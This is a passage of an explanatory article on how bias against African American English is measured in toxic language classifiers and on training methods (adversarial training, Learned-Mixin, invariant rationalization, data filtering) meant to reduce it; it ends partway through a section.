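# Reducing bias against African American English in toxic language classifiers with TwitterAAE dialect labels

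## How dialect bias is measured in toxic language classifiers

Toxic language detection is the automatic sorting of online posts into harmful and harmless ones. Depending on the dataset, "toxic" covers hate speech, abuse, insults or plain swearing. Platforms receive more posts than people can read, so they rely on classifiers, statistical models that learn from posts people have labelled and then give each new post a category or a score. Since 2019, researchers have had evidence that classifiers wrongly flag harmless posts more often when the posts are in African American English.

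African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. More than 30 million people speak it, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Its best-known features include the habitual "be" ("he be working" means that he usually works), the dropped copula ("she at the library") and negative concord ("ain't nobody"). AAE is common among African Americans, but many do not use it or use it only in some settings, and some of its speakers are not African American. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) describes variation within AAE by region, gender and migration history.

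In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested pairs of phrases with Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Alphabet's Jigsaw unit. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as equally harmless, scored 95%.

To measure how often a classifier wrongly flags AAE posts as toxic, a researcher needs to know whether each post is in AAE and whether it is harmless. Tweets come with neither label, so most of this research relies on a single statistical model to identify the dialect and on crowdworkers to judge harm. Both are less reliable than the resulting percentages make them seem.

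### From census blocks to a dialect probability

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) introduced the dialect model in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They started with an archive of 16 billion public tweets from 2013 and kept the 90 million whose coordinates matched a US census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. To focus on casual conversation, they removed retweets, tweets with links or at least three hashtags, and all tweets from accounts with 1,000 or more followers. This left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users, now known as the TwitterAAE corpus.

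For each tweet, the researchers looked up the percentages of non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the tweet's block group. They then averaged each percentage over a user's tweets, and the four averages serve as a rough proxy for the user's likely demographics and neighbourhood.

A neighbourhood is not a dialect, though, and people switch between ways of writing. So the second step is a topic model, in which each of the four demographic categories has its own table of word frequencies and each tweet is a mixture of the categories. The mixture $\theta_m$ of tweet $m$ by user $u$ follows

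$$\theta_m \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha\,\pi_u),$$

where $\pi_u$ is the user's four census numbers and $\alpha$ controls how tightly the tweet must follow them. Fitting the model means going through all the words hundreds of times and reassigning each one to a category. A category becomes likelier for a word if the word already occurs there often, if the rest of the tweet points there, and if the neighbourhood does. A tweet from a mostly black area can therefore end up outside the AAE category because of its words. Blodgett and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 and called the choice inherently difficult, since race and AAE use are only loosely related to begin with.

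Later studies mostly apply the finished model to tweets with no location at all. In that case the census numbers drop out and only the words count. For the word $w_t$ at position $t$, the share that goes to category $k$ is

$$q_t(k) \propto (N_{-t,k} + \alpha_k)\,\phi_{k,w_t},$$

that is, how typical the word is of the category ($\phi$) times how much the other words already point there ($N$), with a small constant $\alpha_k$ that is equal for all four categories. The calculation repeats until the shares settle, which takes about five rounds, and the average over all the words is the tweet's probability for each category. Word order plays no part. A dropped "is" leaves no trace except that one word is missing, so what the model detects is vocabulary and spelling typical of AAE, and grammar only as far as grammar goes along with them.

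The model's AAE category is associated with known features of AAE, at least on average. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were at least as frequent in the category as outside it, and 13 were at least a hundred times as frequent. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as common in tweets by heavy users of AAE vocabulary as in tweets by heavy users of white-aligned English, the model's category for language typical of mostly white areas. The model's other categories worked less well. The "Asian" category picked up a lot of foreign-language text and seems to have served partly as a catch-all.

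### Where the line falls, and how reliable the labels are

The model gives each tweet a probability for each dialect category, so a study that needs AAE tweets has to choose a rule for which ones count. For example, a tweet beginning "iLied", which Ghimire (2025) reproduces from the corpus in *How AI Fails*, has a probability of 0.45 for AAE and 0.40 for white-aligned English. A study that uses the most probable category would count it as AAE, while one with a cutoff of 0.8 would discard it.

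Published cutoffs differ in their thresholds and in whether they apply to users or single tweets. Blodgett and colleagues selected users with at least 80% AAE vocabulary overall and less than 5% from the Hispanic and Asian categories combined. This gave 830,000 AAE tweets and 7.3 million white-aligned ones. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, also used 80% per user, but they averaged over tweets and allowed up to 10% from the other two categories. They got 1.1 million AAE tweets and 14.5 million white-aligned ones from the same corpus. Sap and colleagues applied the 80% cutoff to single tweets.

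A higher probability cutoff does not necessarily produce a purer sample of AAE. The grammatical constructions that Blodgett and colleagues looked for are most frequent in tweets with an AAE probability between 0.7 and 0.8 and become rarer above that, perhaps because the highest-scoring tweets are short. One tweet in Ghimire's AAE sample, with a probability of 0.90, consists only of "Smh" (shaking my head).

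Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, tested the dialect model as a baseline for their own dialect classifier. On a test set with about 230,000 AAE tweets and as many others, its precision for AAE was 0.73 (73% of the tweets it marked as AAE were labeled AAE) and its recall was 0.64 (it found 64% of the tweets labeled AAE). On the full test set, where only 2% of tweets were AAE, recall stayed the same but precision fell to 0.05.

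Precision drops because AAE tweets are rare. Out of 1,000 tweets, about 20 are AAE, and the model finds 13 of them. It also wrongly marks 23% of the other 980, or about 225 tweets, so most of the tweets it marks as AAE are not AAE. Precision in any toxicity dataset therefore depends on how much AAE the dataset contains, which nobody knows independently of the model. The reference labels in this test were TwitterAAE's own automatic labels, which rest partly on location and demographics, rather than a linguist's judgments. The test measures how well a tweet's text recovers those labels.

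The model is an even weaker proxy for race. In a corpus of tweets by users who had stated their own race, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between a tweet's AAE probability and its author being African American. The correlation could be low even if the model detects AAE well, because many tweets by African Americans contain no AAE. A result about AAE tweets therefore may not hold for African American users.

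Papers use different cutoffs for classifying a tweet as toxic, so a false positive rate of 20% in one and 30% in another may describe the same classifier. These rates can be reliably compared only within a single study that uses the same cutoff and test tweets for every method.

### The two toxicity datasets

Most of the corrective work uses two collections of labelled tweets. One is the Davidson dataset (2017), which has 24,783 tweets. Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online lexicon of hate speech, and had at least three crowdworkers judge each tweet by its context rather than by particular words. In the dataset, 19,190 tweets are labelled "offensive", 1,430 are labelled "hate speech" and only 4,163 are labelled as neither. Davidson and colleagues write that AAE is over-represented because some of the search terms are common in it.

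The Founta dataset (2018) is larger and closer to ordinary Twitter. It began as a random sample, to which its creators added negative tweets containing Hatebase terms. Five crowdworkers labelled each tweet. Of the 99,996 tweets, 53,851 are normal, 27,150 abusive, 14,030 spam and 4,965 hateful. Davidson and colleagues wondered whether all the workers, 48% of whom were in Venezuela, knew English well enough to label the tweets, and fewer still were probably familiar with AAE.

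In both datasets, tweets that are more likely to be in AAE are also more likely to be labeled toxic. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between a tweet's AAE probability and the label "offensive" in the Davidson data, and 0.35 for the label "abusive" in the Founta data.

### False positive rates and equality of opportunity

The usual measure of the bias is the false positive rate, computed separately for each dialect group $g$:

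$$\mathrm{FPR}_g = \frac{\text{posts in } g \text{ annotated as harmless that the classifier flags}}{\text{all posts in } g \text{ annotated as harmless}}$$

Equality of opportunity, a fairness criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016, requires that those who qualify for a good outcome get it at the same rate in every group. Here the good outcome is that a post stays up, and harmless posts qualify for it, so the criterion requires equal false positive rates. A stricter criterion, equalized odds, also requires the classifier to catch toxic posts at the same rate in every group.

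Sap and colleagues trained a separate neural classifier on each dataset and computed its false positive rates on held-out tweets from the same dataset. They then ran the classifiers on the TwitterAAE corpus and on Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar's 2018 corpus of tweets by users who reported their own race. The second corpus contains 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 survey participants, 3,184 of them white and 374 African American. Neither corpus has toxicity labels, so the researchers report the average probability that each classifier gave to the toxic class.

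| Measurement | Training data | AAE tweets, or African American authors | White-aligned tweets, or white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, "offensive" | Davidson | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| False positives, "abusive" | Founta | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| TwitterAAE, "offensive" | Davidson | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| TwitterAAE, "abusive" | Founta | 24.6% | 11.4% |
| Self-reported race, "offensive" | Davidson | 20.0% | 13.5% |
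| Self-reported race, "abusive" | Founta | 10.8% | 7.4% |

Later papers tried to reduce the figure in the first row. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier labelled 46% of AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9% of white-aligned tweets. This gap clearly violates equality of opportunity. The "not offensive" group does include a few tweets that annotators labelled as hate speech.

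The same classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets, at 94.3% against 87.5%, because nearly all the AAE tweets in the test data were labeled "offensive". A classifier that flags almost every AAE tweet as offensive is therefore almost always right by that standard. Wrongly flagged tweets make up 46.3% of the AAE tweets labeled non-offensive, but at most 5.7% of all AAE tweets, since that is the classifier's total error rate on them. So at most about 12% of the AAE test tweets were labeled non-offensive, and the 46.3% figure, the most quoted number in this literature, is based only on those tweets.

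On the self-reported race corpus, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 1.5. Part of the reason must be that African American authors do not always write in AAE. But Davidson and colleagues suggest that the dialect model, which identifies AAE by word frequencies, may also rely on some of the same words that toxicity classifiers react to. Selecting tweets by those words would inflate the gap measured with the dialect model. The self-reported race corpus avoids this problem and still shows bias, so it is better evidence that the bias exists, though not of its size. However, the corpus has no toxicity labels, so a difference in scores could also come from a difference in what people posted.

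Davidson and colleagues had a way of probing this. They trained simple word-counting classifiers on five toxicity datasets, including the two above, and all five put AAE tweets into at least one toxic class more often than white-aligned ones. The classifier trained on the Davidson data called 17.3% of AAE tweets offensive, against 6.5% of white-aligned ones. (These are far below the 38.7% and 18.5% in the table, though the training data and the source of the test tweets are the same. The selection of tweets, the type of classifier and the way of counting all differ.)

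The next comparison covered only tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "-a", which was fifteen times as common in the AAE tweets. Among these, AAE tweets were labeled "offensive" 1.2 times as often as white-aligned tweets, down from 2.7 times, and white-aligned tweets were labeled "hate speech" more often. Much of the gap seems tied to a few words, but not all of it. Among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on the Founta data labeled AAE tweets hateful 2.7 times as often as white-aligned tweets.

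### What biased test labels do to the measurement

All of the false positive rates above rely on the annotators' labels to determine what is harmless. If the annotators mistook harmless AAE for toxic language, those errors are in both the training data and the test data, and the rates miss some of the bias they are meant to measure.

Suppose a test set has 100 harmless AAE tweets and 100 toxic ones, and annotators wrongly label 40 of the harmless tweets as toxic. A classifier that has learned the annotators' bias flags all the toxic tweets, the 40 mislabeled ones, and 15 of the other harmless ones. Its true false positive rate is 55%, but its measured rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%, because the 40 mislabeled tweets count as correct detections.

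A perfect classifier would flag only the 100 toxic tweets, but it would be scored as missing 40 toxic posts. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall that these papers use to score detection, would be 0.83, compared with 0.95 for the biased classifier. F1 alone therefore can't show whether a debiasing method that lowers the score by a few points has made detection worse or has moved predictions away from incorrect labels.

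There is good reason to think that some toxicity labels are wrong. In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call AAE offensive. *Annotators with Attitudes*, a 2022 study by an overlapping team, found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts. The number of wrong labels in either dataset is unknown. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other, and said that checking this would take a deep understanding of norms around profanity.

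The same labelling habits also shrink the test data, because a harmless AAE tweet that an annotator marks as toxic is no longer counted when calculating the false positive rate. Spliethöver and colleagues used a different collection, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which has about 45,000 posts. Its test set had 191 AAE posts labelled not offensive, compared with 1,797 others. With 191 posts, a false positive rate of 35% has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points either way, which is larger than many of the improvements that debiasing papers report.

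### Whether the bias persists

Dialect bias appears in both older classifiers and the language models that are replacing them, but recent tests measure it in ways that make their results hard to compare with the 2019 figures.

Ghimire's benchmark of toxic-bert, a widely used public classifier, is the closest to the earlier work. He took 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in what he calls Standard American English (SAE) from the TwitterAAE corpus, all above the 80% cutoff. The mean toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for SAE, which he reports as 1.8 times as toxic. For "identity hate" the factor was 8.8. The classifier flagged more of the AAE tweets at every threshold except the extremes. But Ghimire had no toxicity labels and treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless, so his "false positive rates" are the share of all tweets flagged, and the circularity that worried Davidson and colleagues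 fully applies.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested for bias without the dialect model. He wrote 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration, each in a standard and an AAE version with the same content, and had 19 language models, including GPT-5, judge whether each was toxic. Eighteen of them labeled the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was nine percentage points. Because only the dialect differs within a pair, this is cleaner evidence than any comparison of found tweets. But the set is small, and the AAE versions were made by applying a list of grammatical features by rule, so the bias may be larger or smaller on what AAE speakers actually post.

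Moderation is moving to such models. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) note that Perspective API is deprecated and test possible successors. They gave four purpose-built moderation systems and four general language models 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged the uses to be either derogatory or reclaimed, meaning used among insiders without hostility. All the systems did worst on the n-word, where nearly every system's agreement with the community's judgment was at or below chance. The best score was 0.04, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs, though its makers designed it mainly for conversations with chatbots, not social media posts.

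Reclaimed slurs are a small part of AAE, but they may account for much of the measured bias. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested harmless statements about Black people, rather than statements written in AAE, and found that the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of them, against at most 3.6% for other groups. With the wording held constant across groups, the excess shrank to 3.6 points, and 8 of the model's 13 false positives were reclaimed slurs. This fits what Davidson and colleagues found in 2019 when they held one word fixed. It does not explain Törnberg's result, where the two versions of a message differ in features like "ain't" and a missing "is".

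## Training a classifier to ignore dialect

Annotators labelled AAE tweets toxic more often than other tweets, so a classifier trained on the Founta or Davidson data makes fewer errors if it treats signs of AAE as signs of toxicity. Training adjusts a classifier to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. One group of methods leaves the tweets and labels unchanged and changes the loss so that relying on dialect no longer lowers it.

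### Adversarial training

In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) combined three neural networks. An encoder $H$ turns each tweet into a list of numbers called its representation. From this representation, a toxicity classifier $C$ predicts the toxicity label and an adversary $D$ predicts the dialect label. They labeled a tweet "AAE" if the dialect model gave it at least an 80% probability of being AAE, and "not AAE" otherwise.

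The first phase is ordinary training of the encoder and the toxicity classifier. After it, the representation contains whatever helps to predict the toxicity labels, including dialect. The second phase alternates between two steps. In the first step, the encoder stays fixed while the adversary learns to predict the dialect label of each tweet $x_i$ from its representation $h_i = H(x_i)$. In the second step, the adversary stays fixed while the encoder and the toxicity classifier change. Their aim is to make this sum of two losses, written $\ell$, as small as possible on average:

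$$\alpha\,\ell(C(h_i), y_i) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(D(h_i), 0.5)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the toxicity label $y_i$. The second is smallest when the adversary gives every tweet a 50% chance of being AAE, which amounts to guessing. The adversary then trains again on the changed representation, in case it still contains information about dialect.

Xia and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05, so hiding dialect has 19 times the weight of predicting toxicity. This weight matters less once the adversary's output is close to 0.5, because the second term can hardly fall further and training then mainly reduces the toxicity term. The model overfitted with a much larger $\alpha$ and could hardly detect toxicity with an $\alpha$ near zero.

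They measured false positives on two sets of tweets. One was the AAE tweets that annotators had labelled harmless in the test split of the dataset used for training, and the other was 20,000 tweets from the TwitterAAE corpus, which they assumed were all harmless. The table gives the false positive rates before and after adversarial training.

| Test tweets and wrong label | Trained on Founta | Trained on Davidson |
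|---|---|---|
| AAE tweets in the same dataset, abusive or offensive | 20.94% → 17.69% | 38.27% → 42.59% |
| AAE tweets in the same dataset, hateful | 3.23% → 2.60% | 0.70% → 2.06% |
| TwitterAAE sample, abusive or offensive | 16.44% → 14.29% | 23.68% → 24.34% |
| TwitterAAE sample, hateful | 5.03% → 4.52% | 0.28% → 0.83% |

On the Founta data, all four rates fell, while accuracy dropped only from 81.2% to 80.3% and F1 rose slightly. But the results tables don't include false positive rates for tweets outside AAE, so they don't show whether the gap between the groups narrowed. A classifier that had become less likely to flag any tweet would also have lower rates on AAE.

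Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) provide some of the missing evidence in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They applied adversarial training to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, using half of the Founta data. On 20,000 TwitterAAE tweets, the false positive rate fell from 26.4% to 22.9%. They counted spam as harmful too, so these rates are not comparable with those in the table. They set the flagging threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal, so accuracy is one minus the false positive rate. Their accuracy figures therefore imply an overall false positive rate of about 24% before adversarial training and 25% after. Since the classifier had not become less likely to flag tweets in general, the improvement seems specific to AAE, although the AAE tweets came from a different corpus than the rest.

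Jin and colleagues also checked some of their TwitterAAE tweets by hand and found that 93% were clearly non-toxic. The assumption that all of the tweets are harmless is therefore roughly right, but a few percentage points of each "false positive" rate may come from toxic tweets that were correctly flagged.

### Why it failed on the Davidson data

Xia and colleagues attribute the method's failure on the Davidson data to the test set. Annotators had labelled 97% of its AAE tweets toxic, compared with 71% in the Founta test set. The Davidson set therefore had only 49 non-toxic AAE tweets on which the false positive rate could improve. A rise of 4.3 points is about two of those tweets, so the first row of the table is weak evidence about the method on this dataset.

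This doesn't explain the result on the TwitterAAE sample, though, which has 20,000 tweets and where the false positive rate did not fall either. Jin and colleagues got the same result with RoBERTa. After adversarial training on the Davidson data, its false positive rate on TwitterAAE tweets went from 21.2% to 22.5%. The more likely problem is the training data. If nearly all AAE tweets in it are labeled toxic, the classifier has almost no examples of harmless AAE to learn from.

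One way around this was to do the adversarial training on the other dataset. When Jin and colleagues trained adversarially on the Founta data and then normally on the Davidson data, the rate was 18.8%, compared with 21.0% when both stages used normal training. But the improvement was not consistent. When they trained adversarially on one half of the Founta data and then normally on the other half, the rate was 28.9%, worse than the 26.4% from normal training on the second half alone.

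### How much dialect can go

Adversarial training did not remove dialect information completely. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, the adversary's accuracy at recognising AAE fell by between 2 and 10 points. Toxicity detection accuracy dropped sharply after six epochs (passes through the training data) on the Davidson data and eight on the Founta data. Training against several adversaries at once removed more dialect information but did not reliably lower the false positive rate.

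Some loss of accuracy, measured against the labels, is unavoidable. If the representation contained no trace of dialect, the classifier would flag the same share of AAE tweets as of other tweets. But annotators labelled a much larger share of the AAE tweets toxic, so the classifier would disagree with many of their labels. Whether that makes detection worse depends on how many of those labels are wrong.

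### A second model to absorb the bias

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, passed over adversarial training because the gains had been small. They tried Learned-Mixin, a method that Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer had introduced in 2019 for other language tasks. It trains two models together. The bias-only model receives nothing but the dialect model's four probabilities for a tweet and predicts toxicity from them. The full model, a large version of RoBERTa, reads the tweet itself. During training, the two make a joint prediction:

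$$\hat{p}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\{\log p_i + g(x_i)\log b_i\}$$

$p_i$ and $b_i$ are the probabilities that the full model and the bias-only model, respectively, give to "toxic" and "harmless", and $g(x_i)$ is a learned weight that sets how much the bias-only model counts for this tweet. The softmax makes the results add up to one. With a weight of 1, the formula multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the products.

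Suppose the bias-only model gives an AAE tweet an 80% chance of being toxic, the full model gives it 50%, and the weight $g$ is 1. The joint prediction is then 80% toxic. If the annotators labelled the tweet toxic, the loss is already low, so training does little to make the full model associate AAE with toxicity. If they labelled it harmless, the joint prediction is badly wrong, and the full model has to give "harmless" an 80% chance to bring the joint prediction to 50%. The full model therefore learns mostly from labels that dialect fails to predict. An extra term in the loss discourages $g$ from shrinking to zero, which would switch the bias-only model off. After training, the researchers discard the bias-only model, and the full model classifies alone.

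On the Founta data without spam, the false positive rate for AAE tweets fell from 16.84% to 16.07%, while F1 stayed at about 92.3. Results varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points between training runs, so this small improvement is probably real. Zhou and colleagues also tried relabelling some of the training tweets, which helped considerably more.

They then ran the classifiers on 12,000 tweets from the self-reported race corpus. Without Learned-Mixin, the classifier flagged 12.61% of tweets by African American authors and 7.24% of tweets by white authors. With it, the figures were 12.55% and 7.50%. The gap narrowed from 5.4 to 5.1 points, mostly because the classifier flagged white authors more often. An ordinary classifier trained on a random third of the data had a slightly smaller gap, 5.0 points, so there is little reason to credit Learned-Mixin for the improvement.

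On the Davidson data, where adversarial training had failed, the AAE false positive rate fell from 24.76% to 22.86%. The improvement is smaller than it looks, since the smallest number of test tweets that fits both percentages is 105, with 26 wrongly flagged before and 24 after.

One possible reason Learned-Mixin does so little here is that the bias-only model can capture only what four probabilities express, roughly the average link between AAE and toxicity. If annotators were especially quick to call certain AAE words toxic, the full model can still learn to associate each of those words with toxicity.

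### Selecting words that mean the same in every dialect

Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, restricted which words in a tweet are used to predict its toxicity. Their method, which Chang and colleagues had proposed in 2020 for explaining a classifier's predictions, uses three networks. A generator selects about a fifth of the tweet's words, preferably neighbouring ones, and masks the rest. Two predictors then predict toxicity from the selected words, and one of them also receives the tweet's "environment", which here is its most probable dialect category (AAE, white-aligned English, Hispanic or other).

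Each predictor learns to make its own loss as small as possible. Call the resulting losses $\mathcal{L}_i^*$ for the predictor without the dialect label and $\mathcal{L}_e^*$ for the one with it. The generator $g$ then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_i^* + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \lambda_{\text{diff}}\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathcal{L}_i^* - \mathcal{L}_e^*),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ keeps the selection short and contiguous, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The last term, which Chuang and colleagues weighted by 10, is the advantage of knowing the dialect. Suppose a swear word comes with a toxic label in nine out of ten AAE tweets but in only half of the white-aligned ones. The predictor with the dialect label will do better on tweets with that word, the gap will add to the generator's loss, and the generator will learn to leave the word out. Only the predictor without the dialect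 label goes into use, so the finished classifier doesn't need to know a tweet's dialect.

Invariant rationalization is meant to select words that make the dialect label redundant for predicting toxicity. Strictly speaking, this is incompatible with the goal of adversarial training, which is to remove every sign of dialect. If the selected words contained no sign of dialect, the label would still help predict toxicity because annotators labelled AAE tweets toxic more often. Training therefore pushes the generator, to some extent, to keep words that reveal dialect.

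The method reduced the false positive rate for AAE tweets in the Founta data from 16.9% to 14.0%, with a spread of about one point between training runs. Part of this drop may come from how Chuang and colleagues chose the final version of each debiased model. Among the versions whose F1 was at most 3% below the best, they took the one with the lowest false positive rate on validation data. They describe this rule only for their own method.

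F1 on AAE tweets fell from 95.9 to 93.1. If 71% of the AAE tweets are toxic, as in Xia and colleagues' test set, these scores imply that out of 100 AAE tweets the new classifier wrongly flags about one fewer and misses four or five more toxic ones. The exact numbers depend on the share of toxic tweets, but the extra misses outnumber the avoided false flags for any share that fits the reported scores. Some of those misses may be harmless tweets that annotators mislabelled. Others look like real errors. In one case, the generator left out the insult from a tweet threatening to beat an ex-partner but kept "beat", and the method did not flag the tweet.

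The method succeeds in the same way. An ordinary classifier flagged the tweet "Shits crazy but bet they'll blame us wait for it", though annotators had labelled it harmless. The generator kept only the word "blame", and the new classifier did not flag the tweet.

Chuang and colleagues also built a version whose environments came from word lists instead of dialect, sorting tweets by whether they contained swear words, slurs or the names of minority groups. This cut false positives on tweets that merely named a minority from 8.4% to 3.4%, but raised them on AAE tweets from 16.9% to 19.6%. Deleting all the listed words before training and testing also raised the AAE rate, to 18.7%. When Jin and colleagues blanked out 50 words typical of toxic AAE tweets and trained on the Davidson data, the false positive rate on TwitterAAE tweets rose more, from 21.2% to 37.6%, though it did not rise when they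 trained on the Founta data first. Without the most obvious words, a classifier may rely more on other words typical of AAE. A word list is therefore a poor substitute for a dialect label, even though much of the bias seems tied to a few words.

### Removing dialect from pretrained models

Later studies tried again to erase dialect from the representation, this time with pretrained language models such as BERT. They mostly measure success with a probe, a small new network trained to predict the dialect label from the representation after the toxicity classifier has been trained and frozen. A probe accuracy of 50% is no better than chance.

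| Study | Probe accuracy, ordinary training | Probe accuracy, dialect removed | Compared error rates between groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 93.0% | 59.8% | Yes, for toxic and harmless tweets |
| Hauzenberger and colleagues | 93.0% | 66.0% or 75.4% | No |
| Masoudian and colleagues | 92.9% | 67.5% | Partly, in one combined score |

Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers*, left BERT's weights unchanged and learned which of them to switch off, with one mask for toxicity and another for the group label. They deliberately exaggerated the bias in their training sample, where 85% of the toxic tweets belonged to the Black group and 85% of the harmless ones to the white group, but tested on a balanced sample. The gaps between the groups were smaller than with ordinary or adversarial training, both in the share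 of toxic tweets caught and in the share of harmless tweets wrongly flagged (the false positive rate). Because it measures false positives, this is the most direct evidence from the later work, though only for an artificially strong bias.

It is not quite clear what the groups were. Zhang and colleagues write that the people who wrote the tweets reported their own race. But Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, say the study took its labels from a probabilistic model. Their account seems more likely, since other studies of the Founta data had to infer dialect or race from the text.

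Hauzenberger and colleagues stored the changes that remove dialect in a separate subnetwork, which a user can add to the classifier or leave out. In one version, the subnetwork altered only 0.18% of BERT's parameters. Probe accuracy fell to 66.0% when they trained the subnetwork after the classifier and to 75.4% when they trained both together, and toxicity accuracy dropped by less than one point. They did not measure false positives by dialect, and they left notions of fairness other than blindness to dialect for future work.

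The third study, *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters* (Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues, 2024), made the removal adjustable. Small added modules called gates scale down parts of the representation after each layer of the model, and a setting between 0 and 1 controls how strongly. At full strength, probe accuracy with BERT fell from 92.9% to 67.5%, while toxicity accuracy stayed at 81.0%.

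Masoudian and colleagues also computed a fairness score by comparing how often the classifier recognises each of the four Founta labels in the two dialect groups. For the label "normal", the difference between the groups is close to the difference in false positive rates, but the score averages it with the differences for spam, abuse and hate. The score improved only slightly as the gates took effect, and the researchers conclude that removing information about a group does not necessarily make a classifier's results fairer. Predictions for some individual tweets improved, while others got worse. A harmless complaint about the rain, with the dialect label "AAE", changed from "abusive" to "normal" as the setting rose, while a harmless political tweet with the white-aligned label changed from "normal" to "hateful".

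## Filtering, reweighting and relabelling the training data

Adversarial training, Learned-Mixin and invariant rationalization leave the training data unchanged. Other methods remove tweets, give some tweets more weight than others, or correct labels that look wrong, and then train an ordinary classifier on the result. Zhou and colleagues, who had little success with Learned-Mixin, compared filtering with relabelling on the Founta data. Relabelling worked better, although it affected far fewer tweets.

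### Keeping the tweets that are hard to predict

A classifier learns a shortcut such as "AAE means toxic" from the many tweets where the shortcut matches the annotators' label. Removing enough of those tweets should stop the shortcut from being useful. AFLite and DataMaps, two filters borrowed from other language tasks, don't need dialect labels. Zhou and colleagues used each to cut the training data to a third of its original size.

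*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) describes AFLite, which removes examples whose labels a very simple model can predict. AFLite starts from a fixed representation of every tweet. In each round, it splits the data at random many times, trains a linear classifier on one part of each split, and uses it to predict the labels in the other part. A tweet's predictability score is the share of these predictions that match its label. If 20 classifiers predicted a tweet's label and 19 got it right, the score is 0.95. AFLite then removes the highest-scoring tweets above a threshold, up to a fixed number per round, and rescores the rest.

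DataMaps needs only one training run. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record after each of $E$ epochs how much probability the classifier gives to the annotators' label of an example. If $p_1, \dots, p_E$ are these probabilities, their average is the "confidence":

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_E}{E}$$

The "variability" is the standard deviation of the same probabilities. Suppose annotators labelled a tweet harmless, and over three epochs the classifier gives "harmless" probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25. The confidence is 0.25 and the variability is only 0.04, so the tweet counts as hard, meaning the classifier keeps getting it wrong. A tweet with high confidence and low variability is easy, and one whose probabilities vary widely is ambiguous.

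There was some reason to expect training on only the hardest third of the data to help. Swayamdipta and colleagues tried this on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, and their model scored 87.2% on a separately built test set. A model trained on all the data scored 86.0%, and one trained on a random third scored 85.6%. But they also found that hard examples are often labelling errors, which makes the hardest third an odd choice of training data for a toxicity classifier.

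Labelling errors caused by dialect bias are not random, so they may be distributed differently between easy and hard examples. Because AAE tweets are more often labelled toxic, a harmless one that annotators wrongly called toxic will tend to be easy to classify, while one they correctly called harmless will tend to be hard. Keeping only the hardest third of the data should therefore keep relatively many AAE tweets labelled harmless, and in Zhou and colleagues' data the link between AAE and toxic labels was weaker in that third.

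AFLite hardly changed the false positive rate for AAE tweets. Training on only the hard third of the data lowered it from 16.84% to 13.71%, a much larger drop than Learned-Mixin's. On the self-reported race corpus, however, training on the hard third increased the racial disparity. The classifier trained on all the data flagged African American authors 1.74 times as often as white authors, compared with 1.84 times for the hard third and 1.60 times for a random third.

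Both results can be true if the classifier became less likely to flag any tweet. If the original flagging rates for the two groups, 12.61% and 7.24%, both fell by one percentage point, fewer harmless AAE tweets would probably be flagged, but the ratio would rise to 1.86. So the lower false positive rate on AAE is poor evidence of equal treatment, though the higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that training on the hard third harmed African American authors.

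The random third, which already cast doubt on Learned-Mixin, is awkward here as well: the ratio fell by 0.14 without any debiasing.

### Why a weaker link in the data was not enough

As with Learned-Mixin, the classifier can still associate particular words or word combinations with toxicity after the overall correlation between AAE and toxic labels has fallen.

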